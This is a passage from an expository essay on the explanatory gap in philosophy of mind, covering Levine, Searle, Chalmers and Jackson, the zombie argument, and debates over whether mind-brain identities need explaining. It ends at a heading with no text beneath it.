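Before people knew about molecules, they thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and causes sensations of warmth. Levine says this causal role "exhausts our notion" of heat, so once physicists have shown how moving molecules play the role, there is nothing more to understand. C-fibre firing likewise explains the causal role of pain. A pin pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. But people also think of pain as something that feels a certain way. Levine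 finds nothing about C-fibre firing that makes it fit the feeling of pain better than it would fit some other feeling.

Levine thinks this explains why Kripke's argument is so tempting. If nobody can see why the firing of nerve fibers should hurt, it is easy to imagine the firing without the pain. People cannot imagine molecular motion without heat once they describe properly what they are imagining, because the motion explains everything there is to explain about heat. Levine found a similar idea in John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who thought that God had attached sensations to the movements of particles and could have attached them differently.

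Many materialists in 1983 would have said that Levine had picked the wrong identity. As functionalists, they identified pain with a causal organisation that many different materials could have, just as different machines can run the same program. Levine answered with an example from the American philosopher Ned Block. Suppose the population of China organised itself so that its members affected one another just as the states of a person in pain do. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain. So even if pain is a functional state, people can still ask why that state hurts.

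### Red, green and other pairs

Levine's clearest example is colour. Let R be what happens in the eye and brain of someone looking at a ripe apple, and G what happens when they look at a cucumber. A scientist can explain how R and G let a person tell the two apart. But it seems just as easy to imagine R going with the experience of seeing green, and G with the experience of seeing red. If so, R does not explain why apples look the way they do.

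Farkas objects that this example is unusually favourable to Levine. It is much harder to imagine a swap between pain and the smell of petrol. Pain is unpleasant, which explains why people try to stop it. It has a location, which directs them to the injured part, and it usually gets worse as the damage does. Smells have no location of this kind. If an injured knee smelled of onions and an injured hand of burnt toast, someone who had hurt both might not be able to separate the two smells. Farkas concludes that the feeling of pain suits its causal role very well, and that Levine overlooked this because he tried to connect the feeling directly with C-fibres. Even red and green may not be perfectly interchangeable, because the similarities among shades of red could differ from those among shades of green.

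Farkas is right that feelings and causal roles do not seem to go together arbitrarily. But this uses how pain feels to explain why pain plays its role. It does not explain why anything in the brain feels like something at all, as Farkas says. It also may not explain why a pain is not very slightly stronger or a shade of red very slightly darker. Levine's contrast with heat still holds, but he overstated it when he suggested that C-fibre firing would suit almost any feeling equally well.

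### Gravity and the demand for an explanation

Some facts have no explanation, and Levine considers whether the feeling of pain might be one of them. His example of an unexplained fact is the value of G, the gravitational constant, which sets how strongly any two masses attract each other. Physicists measure this value and do not derive it from anything more basic. Levine accepts it as a brute fact, so he has to say why he is not equally willing to accept that C-fibre firing hurts.

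Levine answers that the two facts belong to different levels of nature. Gravity acts between all masses, however simple, but only highly organised physical systems have minds, and it would be odd for new brute facts to appear at that level. He argues that if materialism is true, we should be able to understand anything that isn't part of basic physics through some mechanism that is part of it. For example, nobody accepts it as a brute fact that ice melts at one temperature and iron at another. A dualist can add basic laws that link brains and experiences, although Smart found such laws hard to believe, but a materialist who says that no explanation exists has to defend brute facts about complicated things.

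Levine admits that this is incomplete. He has no theory of what makes something intelligible, or of when it is reasonable to stop asking for explanations, and says he cannot give "a really adequate answer" without one. This matters because some philosophers think identities never need explaining, an objection he took up in later work.

### Aliens with D-valves

Levine also draws a conclusion about knowledge. Suppose humans meet aliens who wince, complain and avoid injury just as humans do, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic. When a human's C-fibres would fire, an alien's D-valves open. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens have no pain. But pain may be a broader physical state, which a creature is in if either its C-fibres are firing or its D-valves are open, and in that case the aliens do have pain.

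It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these. In humans the narrow state and the broad one always occur together, so no experiment on humans can separate them. The aliens will say they are in pain whichever is true.

Heat does not raise this problem. Molecules in air move freely, while atoms in iron vibrate in place, so someone might have wondered whether hot air and hot iron are hot in the same sense. Physicists can answer this because they know how energy passes between air and iron and when the transfer stops. This explanation lets them identify which similarities matter. Levine thinks that an explanation of why C-fibre firing hurts would likewise show which features of the firing another creature would need to feel pain. Without one, he concludes, materialists could be right that pain is some physical state and still never find out which.

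The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had proposed a way to rule out the broad state. If C-fibre firing alone explains what pain does in humans, then D-valves have no place in an account of human pain. Levine replies that this assumes that whatever explains the effects of pain also settles how it feels, which is the point in dispute. Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, thinks that the effects justify believing an identity but don't make it intelligible. That seems right for humans. If a brain state does everything pain does, this is a good reason to think it is the pain. But it leaves open how different a creature can be and still feel what humans feel.

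Levine still favours materialism and does not conclude from this that dualism is true. *The semantic approach as an anti-physicalist renewal of the explanatory gap problem* (Canning, 2013) quotes his reason from his later book *Purple Haze*. It seems obvious to him that pains and other mental states affect what bodies do, and he can make sense of this only if mental states are made up of something physical. In 1983 he thought that a materialist could escape the problem only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it, which would mean moving some way towards eliminativism.

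### Did science explain heat or redefine it?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle argued that the contrast between heat and pain was less significant than Kripke and Levine supposed. According to Searle, "hot" once meant roughly "what feels hot to us". When scientists discovered that moving molecules cause the feeling, people redefined heat as the motion and treated the feeling as one of its effects. They did this because they were mainly interested in the cause, which helps them predict and control things. The redefinition made it trivially true that heat is molecular motion.

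Searle argues that the facts about heat and pain have the same pattern. When a room is hot, air molecules are moving and the person in the room has a certain experience. When someone is in pain, neurons are firing and the person has a certain experience. People could redefine "pain" as the neural activity that causes the feeling, and pain would then be as reducible as heat. But the feeling would still be there, and it is what people care about when they talk about pain. Searle concludes that consciousness resists reduction only because of how people choose to define their words, and that this has no deep consequences.

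One reason to doubt this history is that people could tell heat from the feeling of heat long before they knew about molecules. If someone warms one hand, chills the other and then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but nobody concludes that the water has two temperatures. Kripke would add that discovering what something is does not change the meaning of its name. Biologists who discovered that whales are not fish were correcting a mistake about fish, not redefining the word. If he is right, heat and pain themselves differ, because heat can exist when nobody feels it and pain cannot.

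Even if Searle is right about the history, we can test his conclusion by imagining people with different interests. A community that cared only about comfort and used "heat" for the feeling of warmth would find "heat is molecular motion" as puzzling as many people find "pain is C-fibre firing". Anaesthetists who began to use "pain" for the nerve activity they try to suppress would no longer find "pain is nerve activity" puzzling. So interests do affect which sentences sound puzzling, but changing what the words mean moves the puzzle to another sentence without solving it. The first community would still understand why ice melts without understanding why warmth feels as it does. The anaesthetists would need another word for what their patients complain about, and could then ask why nerve activity causes that.

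*Searle on consciousness and dualism* similarly objects that Searle's conclusion depends on an unusual sense of "reduction". Philosophers normally reduce one thing to another by showing that it is nothing over and above the other, and redefining a word cannot make that true. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, agreed with Searle that the scientific account of heat depends on leaving out how heat feels. But Searle also held that consciousness is a physical property of the brain, and Nagel could not see what "physical" meant when applied to something irreducibly subjective. He thought Searle was defending a kind of dualism while refusing to call it that.

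### Where the feeling of heat went

If Nagel and Searle are right about what the science left out, Levine's contrast may seem unfair. On this view, heat looks completely explained only because scientists treated the way it feels as part of the mind, so their account of heat no longer had to explain it. Heat would then not be a case in which science explained everything about something people know by feeling.

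Levine anticipated this objection and largely accepts it. He says that people who object that molecular motion does not explain how heat feels are raising the problem he is writing about, because how heat feels is a fact about experience. He had claimed that experiences resist physical explanation, and the experience of warmth is another example.

This is a good reply, but it forces Levine to qualify what he said about heat. He counted causing sensations of warmth as part of heat's causal role. To explain that whole role, scientists would have to explain how heat produces those sensations, and on his own view they cannot fully do so. So the identity of heat with molecular motion leaves nothing out only if we count heat's effects on ice, mercury and skin but exclude the sensations of warmth.

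Paul Churchland, a Canadian materialist, drew a more hopeful conclusion in the London Review of Books in 1994. He argued that the theory of heat does not explain how warmth feels because that would take a theory of the brain, which scientists had only recently begun to build. He added that the theory also does not explain how heat affects Peru's gross national product, yet nobody concludes that Peru's economy is non-physical.

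Churchland is right that physicists who studied gases were not trying to explain sensations, so their failure to do so is not evidence for dualism. But it is fairly clear how to explain the Peruvian case. Hot weather affects crops, fisheries and workers, and these affect what the country produces. People who feel the explanatory gap cannot see what the corresponding steps would be from the activity of neurons to the feeling of warmth. A theory of the brain may eventually supply them. The theory of heat explained why hot things behave as they do without having to explain a feeling, so it is not a precedent for this.

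## Water is H2O

Levine thought that science had made heat intelligible but not pain, and he admitted that he had no theory of what makes something intelligible. The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson offered one in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). They argue that a perfect reasoner who knew enough basic facts and had the everyday concept of water could work out that water is H2O. If they are right, this identity is intelligible because someone could derive it. The question about pain is then whether the same reasoner could work out that a certain brain process hurts.

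"Water is H2O" is still a posteriori, because the reasoner starts from facts that people can know only by observation. Only the step from those facts to the conclusion is a priori.

### Deriving water from physics

People think of water as, roughly, the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills rivers and lakes. Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, sums up the derivation in three lines. With his abbreviation "waterish stuff" written out, they are:

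1. H2O is the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes around here.
2. If H2O is the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes around here, then water is H2O.
3. Therefore water is H2O.

Anyone who has the concept of water can accept line 2 without knowing any chemistry. Line 1 has to come from the physical facts. The oxygen end of an H2O molecule has a slight negative charge and the hydrogen ends a slight positive one, so the molecules attract one another. At ordinary temperatures this attraction holds them together without fixing them in place, so they flow. They absorb very little visible light, so a glassful is clear. The physical facts also include where the molecules are. Enormous numbers of them run downhill in channels, collect in hollows, evaporate, fall back as drops and pass down animals' throats. This description does not use the word "water", but someone who has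 the concept can tell that it describes water.

The reasoner can derive other truths about water in the same way. At 100°C and normal air pressure, H2O vapour pushes outwards as hard as the air pushes in, so bubbles of vapour can form and grow throughout the liquid. People call that boiling, so water boils at 100°C.

Nobody has carried out the whole derivation, and no human could keep track of every particle. Chalmers and Jackson ask what someone could work out in principle. They imagine a person with a machine that stores all the physical facts and calculates how matter behaves on a larger scale. The person can point it at any part of the world and find out what things there do and how they look. Someone with this machine and no other information about the world could find out where the water is.

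### What the reasoner starts from

The physical facts are not quite enough for this, so Chalmers and Jackson allow the reasoner four sets of truths, which they label P, T, I and Q.

P contains the truths of a completed physics, including the position and motion of every particle and the basic laws. T is the statement that this is all there is. P and T together rule out angels. P alone does not, just as a list of the furniture in a room does not rule out a piano unless somebody adds that the list is complete.

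*I* contains truths of the form "I am this person" and "now is this time". Without them, the reasoner could not locate herself in the world that the other truths describe. Suppose the rivers on some distant planet contain XYZ, philosophers' name for an imaginary substance that looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. A reasoner who did not know which planet she was on could not tell whether the liquid around her was H2O or XYZ.

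Q contains the truths about how every experience feels. People recognise water partly by its look and taste, so the reasoner may need to know how H2O looks and tastes to them. She needs such facts even more for colour and heat.

Chalmers and Jackson include Q, the facts about experience, so as not to prejudge whether physics can explain experience. If the reasoner can derive Q from the physical facts, adding it gives her nothing new. If she can't, experience is the only thing missing, because once she has Q she can also derive the everyday truths about water, heat and life. They defend this only for ordinary truths about nature, but *Blocking the A Priori Passage* notes that some philosophers think a reasoner could derive every truth from these four sets.

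Physics may therefore not completely explain water either. Chalmers and Jackson accept that scientists explain water, colour and heat except for how they appear to people. Levine had to qualify his claim about heat in the same way.

### The same derivation for pain

In the case of pain, the reasoner may use P, T and I but not Q, because Q already includes how pain feels. The derivation would be:

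1. C-fibre firing is the state that injury typically causes and that makes people wince, complain and pull away.
2. If C-fibre firing is the state that injury typically causes and that makes people wince, complain and pull away, then pain is C-fibre firing.
3. Therefore pain is C-fibre firing.

The reasoner can get line 1 from physics by following the signals from the injured skin to the muscles. If the concept of pain is just the concept of a state with this causal role, as Armstrong and Lewis thought, line 2 is also true and there is no explanatory gap. But people who feel the gap reject line 2 because they can imagine a state that has this causal role and doesn't hurt.

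People who feel the gap would accept line 2 if it described pain as the state that feels like this, where "this" is what they notice when they stub a toe. But line 1 would then have to say that C-fibre firing feels like this, and the reasoner could not derive that from facts about nerve signals. She can derive line 1 only if it leaves out the feeling, but then line 2 must leave it out too, and people who feel the gap would not accept it.

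In their joint paper, Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether anyone could find a way around this. Chalmers thinks nobody could. According to Polger, Jackson rejects the contrast between water and consciousness and thinks materialists need a derivation for both.

A materialist could accept that pain is C-fibre firing without deriving the identity, simply because the two always occur together. Chalmers and Jackson object that this identity would play the same role as one of the dualist's laws and be just as unexplained, an objection that Smart's appeal to simplicity already faced. The materialist would believe in fewer kinds of thing than the dualist, but would understand no better why the brain process hurts.

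Chalmers and Jackson argue that other identities in science can be derived from deeper facts. For example, someone who knew everything that DNA does in reproduction and development could work out that genes are DNA. When scientists find a regularity in nature that nobody could derive from anything deeper, they call it a basic law. On this view, a link between brain states and experiences that nobody could derive would also be a basic law, even if materialists called it an identity. Materialists can consistently reply that this identity is unlike all the others, but then they can no longer support it by comparing pain with water.

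### The zombie argument

None of this shows that materialism is false. Pain might be a brain process even if nobody could derive that it is. But as Chalmers points out in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, several popular arguments for dualism go from a gap in what people can know to a gap in nature. One is the argument that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible.

Kripke's account of water casts doubt on this step from conceivability to possibility. People can conceive of water not being H2O, although on his account that is impossible. Chalmers responds by distinguishing two ways of applying a word to an imagined situation. In the first, if chemists announced that they had made a mistake and that the rivers had contained another substance, XYZ, all along, people would conclude that water is XYZ. In the second, we accept that the chemists were right about H2O and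 ask what would have been the case if XYZ had filled the rivers instead. Kripke would say that the rivers would then have contained no water, only something very like it.

So what "water" applies to in an imagined situation depends on whether we treat that situation as one that may turn out to be actual, or only as an alternative to the actual world. The theory is called two-dimensional because it assigns a word both patterns of application. According to the theory, people who conceive of water that is not H2O are thinking of a world that really is possible, with XYZ in its rivers, and are using "water" as they would if that world turned out to be their own.

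Chalmers thinks that words for experiences work differently. If a state hurts, it is pain, whether we treat the situation as one that may be actual or as a mere alternative. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts could not rule out a priori a world with exactly those facts and no experience. In this strict sense, a zombie world is conceivable.
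2. If a situation is conceivable in this sense, some possible world fits its description when we use our words as we would if that world turned out to be actual.
3. Words for experiences and for basic physical properties apply to the same things whether we treat a world as actual or as a mere alternative.
4. So there is a possible world that is physically identical to ours and contains no experience.
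5. If materialism is true, the physical facts settle all the others, and no such world is possible.
6. So materialism is false.

Materialists who define pain by its causal role reject step 1. They think a being with the right physical states would be in pain, and a perfect reasoner could see this. Materialists who think the derivation fails usually accept step 1 and reject step 2, so they have to say that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Chalmers and Jackson reply that in every other case where people had to discover a necessary truth, some possible world explains why it seemed that things might have turned out otherwise. The world with XYZ does this for water, and they argue that zombies would be the only exception.

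One can also reject step 3. Perhaps "mass" applies to whatever makes things resist a push, and in the zombie world something other than our mass does that. That world would then match ours in everything physicists can describe, but would not be physically identical to it. Chalmers accepts that this would block the argument, but it would do so only if matter had a nature, beyond what physics describes, that accounted for experience. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and many materialists would hesitate to call it materialism.

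The philosopher Katalin Balog objected that a zombie could use the same reasoning, word for word, to argue that its own consciousness was not physical. Balog thinks the zombie would start from true premises and reach a false conclusion, so the reasoning must be faulty. Chalmers and Jackson reply that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is not saying anything true, so it does not start from true premises. Balog's objection works only if the zombie's word "conscious" refers to a physical state of the zombie. Many materialists think our own word refers to a physical state, so they have some reason to say the same of the zombie's, but a dualist will deny both claims.

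### Do people have definitions of everyday words?

Chalmers and Jackson were replying to the American philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker. In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), Block and Stalnaker denied that anyone could derive even the truths about water from physics and a grasp of concepts. If they are right, our inability to derive the truths about pain in this way does not distinguish pain from water.

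One of Block and Stalnaker's objections is that people have no definition of "water" that would support the derivation. "The clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes" is only a rough description, and it does not settle what to say if two different liquids fit it. When chemists discovered that the stones people called jade consist of two different minerals, people decided that there were two kinds of jade. When doctors discovered that several diseases caused the symptoms they called rheumatism, the word came to stand for the group of symptoms. Block and Stalnaker doubt that the meanings of the words had settled these questions in advance. They think people decide such cases by looking for the simplest description that changes least in what they already say.

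Chalmers and Jackson agree that nobody has an exact definition of "water", but deny that the derivation needs one. They draw a comparison with a case about knowledge that the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described in 1963. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, but most people who hear the story judge that it is not knowledge.

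Philosophers spent the next four decades trying to define knowledge and never agreed on a definition. But people could judge that Smith lacks knowledge without one, using only the details of the story and their grasp of the concept. Chalmers and Jackson think people can judge what would count as water in the same way, given a detailed enough description of a situation.

Chalmers and Jackson say the same about jade. If somebody had described the two minerals in advance, people could have worked out that there would be two kinds of jade. Where people could not have worked out the answer, as perhaps with rheumatism, they say the old concept was vague and was replaced with a more exact one. This reply is hard to test, because whatever people end up saying, one can claim either that the old concept already settled the matter or that people have changed it. But Gettier's case shows that a lack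 of definitions is not enough to refute them.

### Simplicity and background knowledge

Block and Stalnaker also argued that scientists accept identities because they make theories simpler, not because concepts imply them. In a passage Schwarz quotes, they say it is not "contradictory or conceptually incoherent" to think that heat and molecular energy are two things. Scientists reject this idea on methodological grounds. Block and Stalnaker imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does, at the same times and places. No observation would rule it out, but it would be an unnecessary complication.

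Chalmers and Jackson agree that scientists rely on simplicity to find out what the world contains. But they argue that once the reasoner knows the physical facts and that there is nothing else, she can rule out ghost heat without considering simplicity again. Block and Stalnaker object that the claim "that is all" is not a truth of physics. Chalmers and Jackson grant this and never claimed otherwise.

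Materialists may think they could also use "that is all" to close the gap about pain. If the world contains only physical things and people are in pain, then pain must be physical. This inference is sound, but a reasoner learns from it only that some physical state is pain. She still cannot work out which one, or why it hurts, whereas with water she can see how H2O does what water does.

A further objection is that judgements about imagined cases depend on more than concepts. Block and Stalnaker point out that people who grow up in a scientific culture absorb its theories and methods. They may have learnt, for example, that the world is fairly simple, and rely on this without noticing. If so, their judgements about water are not a priori, even if they reach them just by thinking.

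Chalmers and Jackson reply that people could still judge what would count as water in a world that is not simple, so those judgements cannot rest on the belief that the world is simple. The reasoner can tell from the facts she starts with whether the actual world is simple, so she need not rely on what she learnt earlier.

Polger thinks this misses part of the objection. When people learn a concept, they also learn a good deal about the things it applies to. So when they judge that the stuff in the river is water, or that Smith's true belief is not knowledge, they may be using what they know about the world as well as the concept. Chalmers and Jackson could say that this knowledge is a priori too. But then they would be assuming that people can gain substantial knowledge of the world just by thinking, and Polger doubts that materialists have to accept that this is possible.

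Polger is right that Chalmers and Jackson have not shown that the concept alone is enough. But this helps materialists explain pain only if some background knowledge could connect nerve signals with hurting. Anyone who knows that liquids flow and that things have parts too small to see can use this knowledge to connect H2O with the stuff in a river. It is hard to think of similar knowledge that would help with pain.

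Some philosophers think explanations have to start from identities instead of ending with them. In *Tagging the World*, Fazekas (2012) argues that scientists often assume an identity without explaining it, and keep it if it helps them explain other things. He proposes such an identity for experience. The brain's central processes can break down some of what the senses deliver into parts, but not all of it. Fazekas identifies the simplest felt qualities, such as a plain patch of red, with the way the pieces that can't be broken down appear to those processes. This would explain why people cannot say what red is like by listing its parts. Fazekas aims to explain scientifically why people have the explanatory gap, and does not claim to close it.

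### Carruthers on describing what needs explaining

In *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’*, Peter Carruthers (2004) accepts most of what Chalmers and Jackson say, at least for the sake of argument. He grants that successful explanations of this kind come with an a priori derivation, and that nobody could derive how pain feels if we describe it with a concept that people apply just by recognising the feeling. Whatever a scientist told them about the brain, people using such a concept could still think that all of it might be true without this feeling.

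But Carruthers denies that an explanation has to cover pain under every description. Suppose someone holds up five fingers. The number of fingers is five, and it is also the smallest prime greater than three. In one sense these are two facts, because stating them takes different concepts, but in another sense they are one fact described in two ways. Carruthers thinks scientists have to explain each fact in the second sense, but not under all its descriptions, since there are infinitely many.

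Scientists could instead explain pain as an outsider would describe it. They could explain why people can tell immediately that they are in pain, why they find the feeling hard to put into words, why it seems private, and why they are convinced that no account of the brain could capture it. Carruthers thinks that once scientists had explained all this, we would have good reason to believe that they had explained the feeling itself, and we would understand why it would always seem to us that they had not.

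Carruthers compares this with astronomy. People once asked why the sun moves across the sky. Astronomers instead explained why it seems to move, and nobody now thinks they left anything out. Carruthers admits that pain is different in that people will go on believing they have this feeling, whereas they gave up the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

The astronomers could ignore the sun's motion because there was no such motion, but Carruthers thinks the feeling is real. The example of the fingers does not help either, because anyone who can count and knows what a prime is can get from one description to the other. People who feel the gap complain that nobody can do this for pain. Carruthers has shown that there could be good evidence that pain is a certain physical state, and a good explanation of why people still find this puzzling. But we would accept the identity on that evidence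 without seeing how it could be true.

### How much of the contrast survives

If nobody could derive the truths about water, the zombie argument would lose its main support. A reasoner who knew all four sets of truths could not rule out a world where they hold but there is no water. Such a world would be conceivable in the strict sense, yet everyone agrees that it is impossible. Materialists could then say that zombies are also conceivable but impossible.

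The explanatory gap does not depend on whether identities can be derived, so Levine's contrast between water and pain holds even if Block and Stalnaker are right about how scientists come to accept identities. Suppose chemists accept that water is H2O only because it makes their theories simpler. They can still use the identity to explain why water flows, freezes and dissolves salt. Carruthers points out that if they couldn't, we would not think they had explained what water is, even if the identity were true. Neuroscientists who accept that pain is a certain brain process can use this to explain why people pull away from a flame, but not why the burn hurts.

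A better way to narrow the contrast is to look for gaps within physics. Schaffer, in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, points out that explaining water takes two steps, from atoms to the H2O molecule and from H2O to water. Philosophers have argued mostly about the second step, but Schaffer is interested in the first. Chalmers and Jackson raise a similar worry when they ask whether we know a priori that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In fact, a molecule has very slightly less mass than its separate atoms. Chalmers and Jackson suggest adding any principles relating wholes to their parts to the physical truths that the reasoner starts with.

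If the reasoner needs principles she cannot derive just to get from atoms to molecules, materialists can ask why they can't add one linking brain states to feelings. Levine's answer about gravity applies here too. The principles about mass hold for all matter, however simple, and involve only physical quantities. A principle about pain would apply only to creatures with complicated nervous systems, and it would refer to the feeling that materialists want to explain.

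Block continued his debate with Jackson about these questions in a 2019 reply on a priori necessitation. Other materialists think derivability is irrelevant. In *Why Are Mind-Brain Identities Peculiar?*, Papineau agrees that there is something odd about identifying pain with a brain process, but denies that the oddity comes from being unable to derive the identity from physics.

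## Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens

Papineau is one of several materialists who think that nobody has to derive or explain "pain is a brain process", because identities do not need explaining. Their favourite comparison is with Samuel Clemens, who began signing newspaper articles "Mark Twain" in 1863. People can ask why he chose that name, and the usual answer is that he borrowed the Mississippi boatmen's call for water two fathoms deep. They can also ask how anyone knows that Twain and Clemens were the same man. But it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens, because there was only one man, and nobody can explain why a man is himself. If pain is a brain process, these materialists say, it makes just as little sense to ask why it is.

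### One life, not two

Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, traces this view to a 1966 paper by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim argued that if people are in pain when, and only when, they are in a certain brain state, we can explain this by saying that pain is that brain state. In the same way, we can explain why water and H2O always occur together by saying that water is H2O. But he thought it makes no sense to then ask why pain is that brain state, just as it makes no sense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since both names refer to the same Roman orator.

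Block and Stalnaker make the point with a story about historians in the distant future, some of whom study Mark Twain and others Samuel Clemens. At a conference, a Clemens scholar sees a list of the events in Twain's life and is astonished that they exactly match the events in Clemens's life. The scholar wonders what could explain the correlation. It needs no explanation, because Twain and Clemens were the same person. Once the historians realise this, they stop looking for an explanation.

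Block and Stalnaker also think that identities help to explain other things. Seeger, in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, quotes their remark that identities allow a "transfer of explanatory and causal force" that correlations do not. If heat is the motion of molecules, then heat does whatever the motion does. We couldn't infer this if heat merely accompanied the motion. Block and Stalnaker think this transfer is a good reason to believe such identities.

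### Papineau's search for something unexplained

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, argues that the gap does not come from our inability to derive truths about pain from physics. He points out that people accept many identities they cannot derive from physics, without feeling any gap. His examples involve names or words like "today", which he thinks have no descriptive meaning to reason from.

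These examples are open to dispute. Chalmers and Jackson let their reasoner know what time it is, so she can work out what day it is. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers says she could also derive that Twain is Clemens. That seems plausible, since she could follow a boy from Missouri through his life, see him write the books, and trace readers' use of the name "Mark Twain" back to him.

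Papineau relies more on a challenge to name facts that we can explain if we have derived an identity, but cannot explain if we have only accepted it on evidence. He considers four candidates and rejects them all.

Papineau thinks there is nothing to explain about why water is H2O, although someone who can derive this identity may seem to have explained it. His reason is that identities are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise.

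People often find evidence for an identity without deriving it, although Jackson has argued that materialists who cannot derive their identities have no grounds for believing them. Water expands when it freezes, and so does H2O, which is good evidence that they are the same. This is evidence whether people learnt that water expands from the meaning of the word or from a burst pipe. Similarly, people can learn from experience that injury causes pain, and use this as evidence about what pain is.

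The third candidate is realization. One state realizes another if being in the first is a way of being in the second. Pain might be the broader state of having some internal state or other that injury causes and that makes you avoid further injury. C-fibre firing would then realize pain in humans, and some other process might realize it in an octopus. We could explain why C-fibre firing realizes pain by showing that it plays this role in humans. We would first need to know that pain is the broader state, but we could have learnt that from evidence too.

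Finally, Papineau argues that any true identity does equally well at explaining how pain behaves, whether or not we can derive it. If pain is C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing makes people pull away from a hot stove, then we know why pain makes them pull away. He concludes that mind-brain identities would leave nothing unexplained if we could fully believe them.

Papineau is right that evidence can do as much as a derivation in the second, third and fourth cases. But he describes the fourth case differently for water and for pain. The features of water he wants to explain include being colourless and tasteless, while the features of pain are that injury causes it and that it leads to avoidance. He leaves out the fact that pain hurts, which is what people who feel the gap want explained. He can say that "hurting" is just another name for the brain state, not a further feature of it. That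 may be true, but his opponents deny it, and his search gives them no reason to accept it.

### Levine on identities that leave a question

Levine took up this argument in his book *Purple Haze* (2001). He agrees that nobody can explain why a thing is itself. When people seem to be asking for that, he says, they want either evidence for the identity or an account of how a single thing can have two very different properties. Someone may wonder how the grown man in front of them can be the little boy they met twenty years ago, or how a smooth, continuous liquid can be a collection of molecules. Both questions make sense and have answers. The boy grew up, and the molecules are too small to see one by one.

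Levine calls an identity "gappy" if people can still intelligibly ask for an explanation of it. Kostić (2011), in *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation*, describes Levine's two cases. In the first, a chemist explains why water boils at 100°C by describing what H2O molecules do at that temperature and adding that water is H2O. Once the chemist has described the behavior of H2O in enough detail, anyone who asks why water is H2O can only be asking what justifies the claim. In the second, someone is having a reddish experience because they are in brain state B, and being in B is having a reddish experience. Levine thinks that no amount of further detail about the brain would stop us asking why being in B is having a reddish experience.

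Levine uses the materialists' own principle against them. On that principle, a true identity leaves only questions about the evidence or about how one thing can have two properties. We still have a question about pain when the evidence is in, so how pain feels looks like a second property. Levine does not conclude that materialism is false. In his later book *Quality and Content*, he says that "once the identity claim is accepted, then the necessity comes along for free". So he agrees with Papineau that the difficulty is in accepting the identity.

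Seeger objects that a materialist will want to know why one identity is gappy and the other is not. Seeger answers that people think of water, but not pain, in terms of its causal role. This brings back the idea that identities are intelligible when people can derive them. Levine had given up that idea by 1999, and held instead that people accept that water is H2O because of what the identity explains, not because of any analysis of the word "water".

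Kostić thinks Levine still assumes that an explanation is intelligible only if it comes from analysing concepts. Against this, Kostić cites an example of Block's. An absent-minded teacher shows a student a cat and says that the French word for it is "chat". Later that day the teacher shows the student the same cat and repeats the lesson. The student wrongly thinks there were two cats and forms two concepts. Two concepts therefore do not require two things or two properties, and Kostić thinks that seeing this makes the identity of an experience with a brain state fully intelligible.

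The example answers anyone who infers that there are two properties just because there are two concepts. But the student stops being puzzled after learning that there was only one cat, because it is easy to see how the same cat could be there in the morning and the afternoon. People can learn that pain may be one state with two concepts and remain as puzzled as before. The word "gappy" describes a difference between water and pain that Papineau also accepts and tries to explain, though Seeger is right that the word itself does not explain it.

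### Can one identity explain another?

Morris thinks that Papineau and Levine are both wrong to say that identities cannot be explained. He finds a tension in what materialists say about identities, which they recommend because identities help to explain things. For example, slowing down H2O molecules makes them form a lattice. This explains why cooling water makes it freeze, provided that water is H2O, temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules, and freezing is the forming of a lattice. But if "water is H2O" meant only that water is itself, it would contribute nothing to this explanation. It contributes because it lets us move from one description to another.

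But then identities can explain other identities in the same way. Suppose one person knows a writer as Mark Twain, another knows him as Samuel Langhorne, and a third knows him as Sam Clemens. We can explain why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens by saying that Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne, and Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens. Morris sees no reason to reject this explanation if we accept the one about freezing.

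Morris also rejects Papineau's argument that necessary truths do not call for explanation, since mathematicians explain necessary truths all the time. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square number: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and so on. This could not have been otherwise, but we can still explain it. If we lay out counters in a square, the next odd number is the number of counters we need to add along two adjacent sides to make the next larger square.

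Morris admits that his explanations of identities are not very deep, since any two of the three identities about Twain explain the third, which allows the explanations to be circular. He also accepts that an identity may be true even if nobody can explain it. But he thinks his conclusion helps materialists. If we can sensibly ask for an explanation of any identity, then being able to ask for one about pain is no sign that pain involves a second property. Levine would have to show that the question about pain goes beyond the one we can ask about water.

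The abstract of *Type-Identity Statements and the Explanatory Gap* suggests a way to do this. It accepts that there is nothing to explain when an identity links two names of an individual, but not when it links kinds of thing from different levels of theory. This seems right. The names "Twain" and "Clemens" carry almost no information about the man, so there is little that could seem inconsistent. "Water" and "H2O" carry much more. People think of water as smooth and continuous, and of H2O as a vast number of separate particles. Chemists answered the real question of how one thing could be both.

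"Pain is a brain process" is more like "Water is H2O" than "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens." People know a lot about their pains, and neuroscientists know a lot about nerve cells, but it is not obvious how the two kinds of knowledge fit together. The Twain example shows that it is senseless to ask why a thing is itself, but people who ask why a brain process hurts may be asking something else.

### Do materialists believe their own theory?

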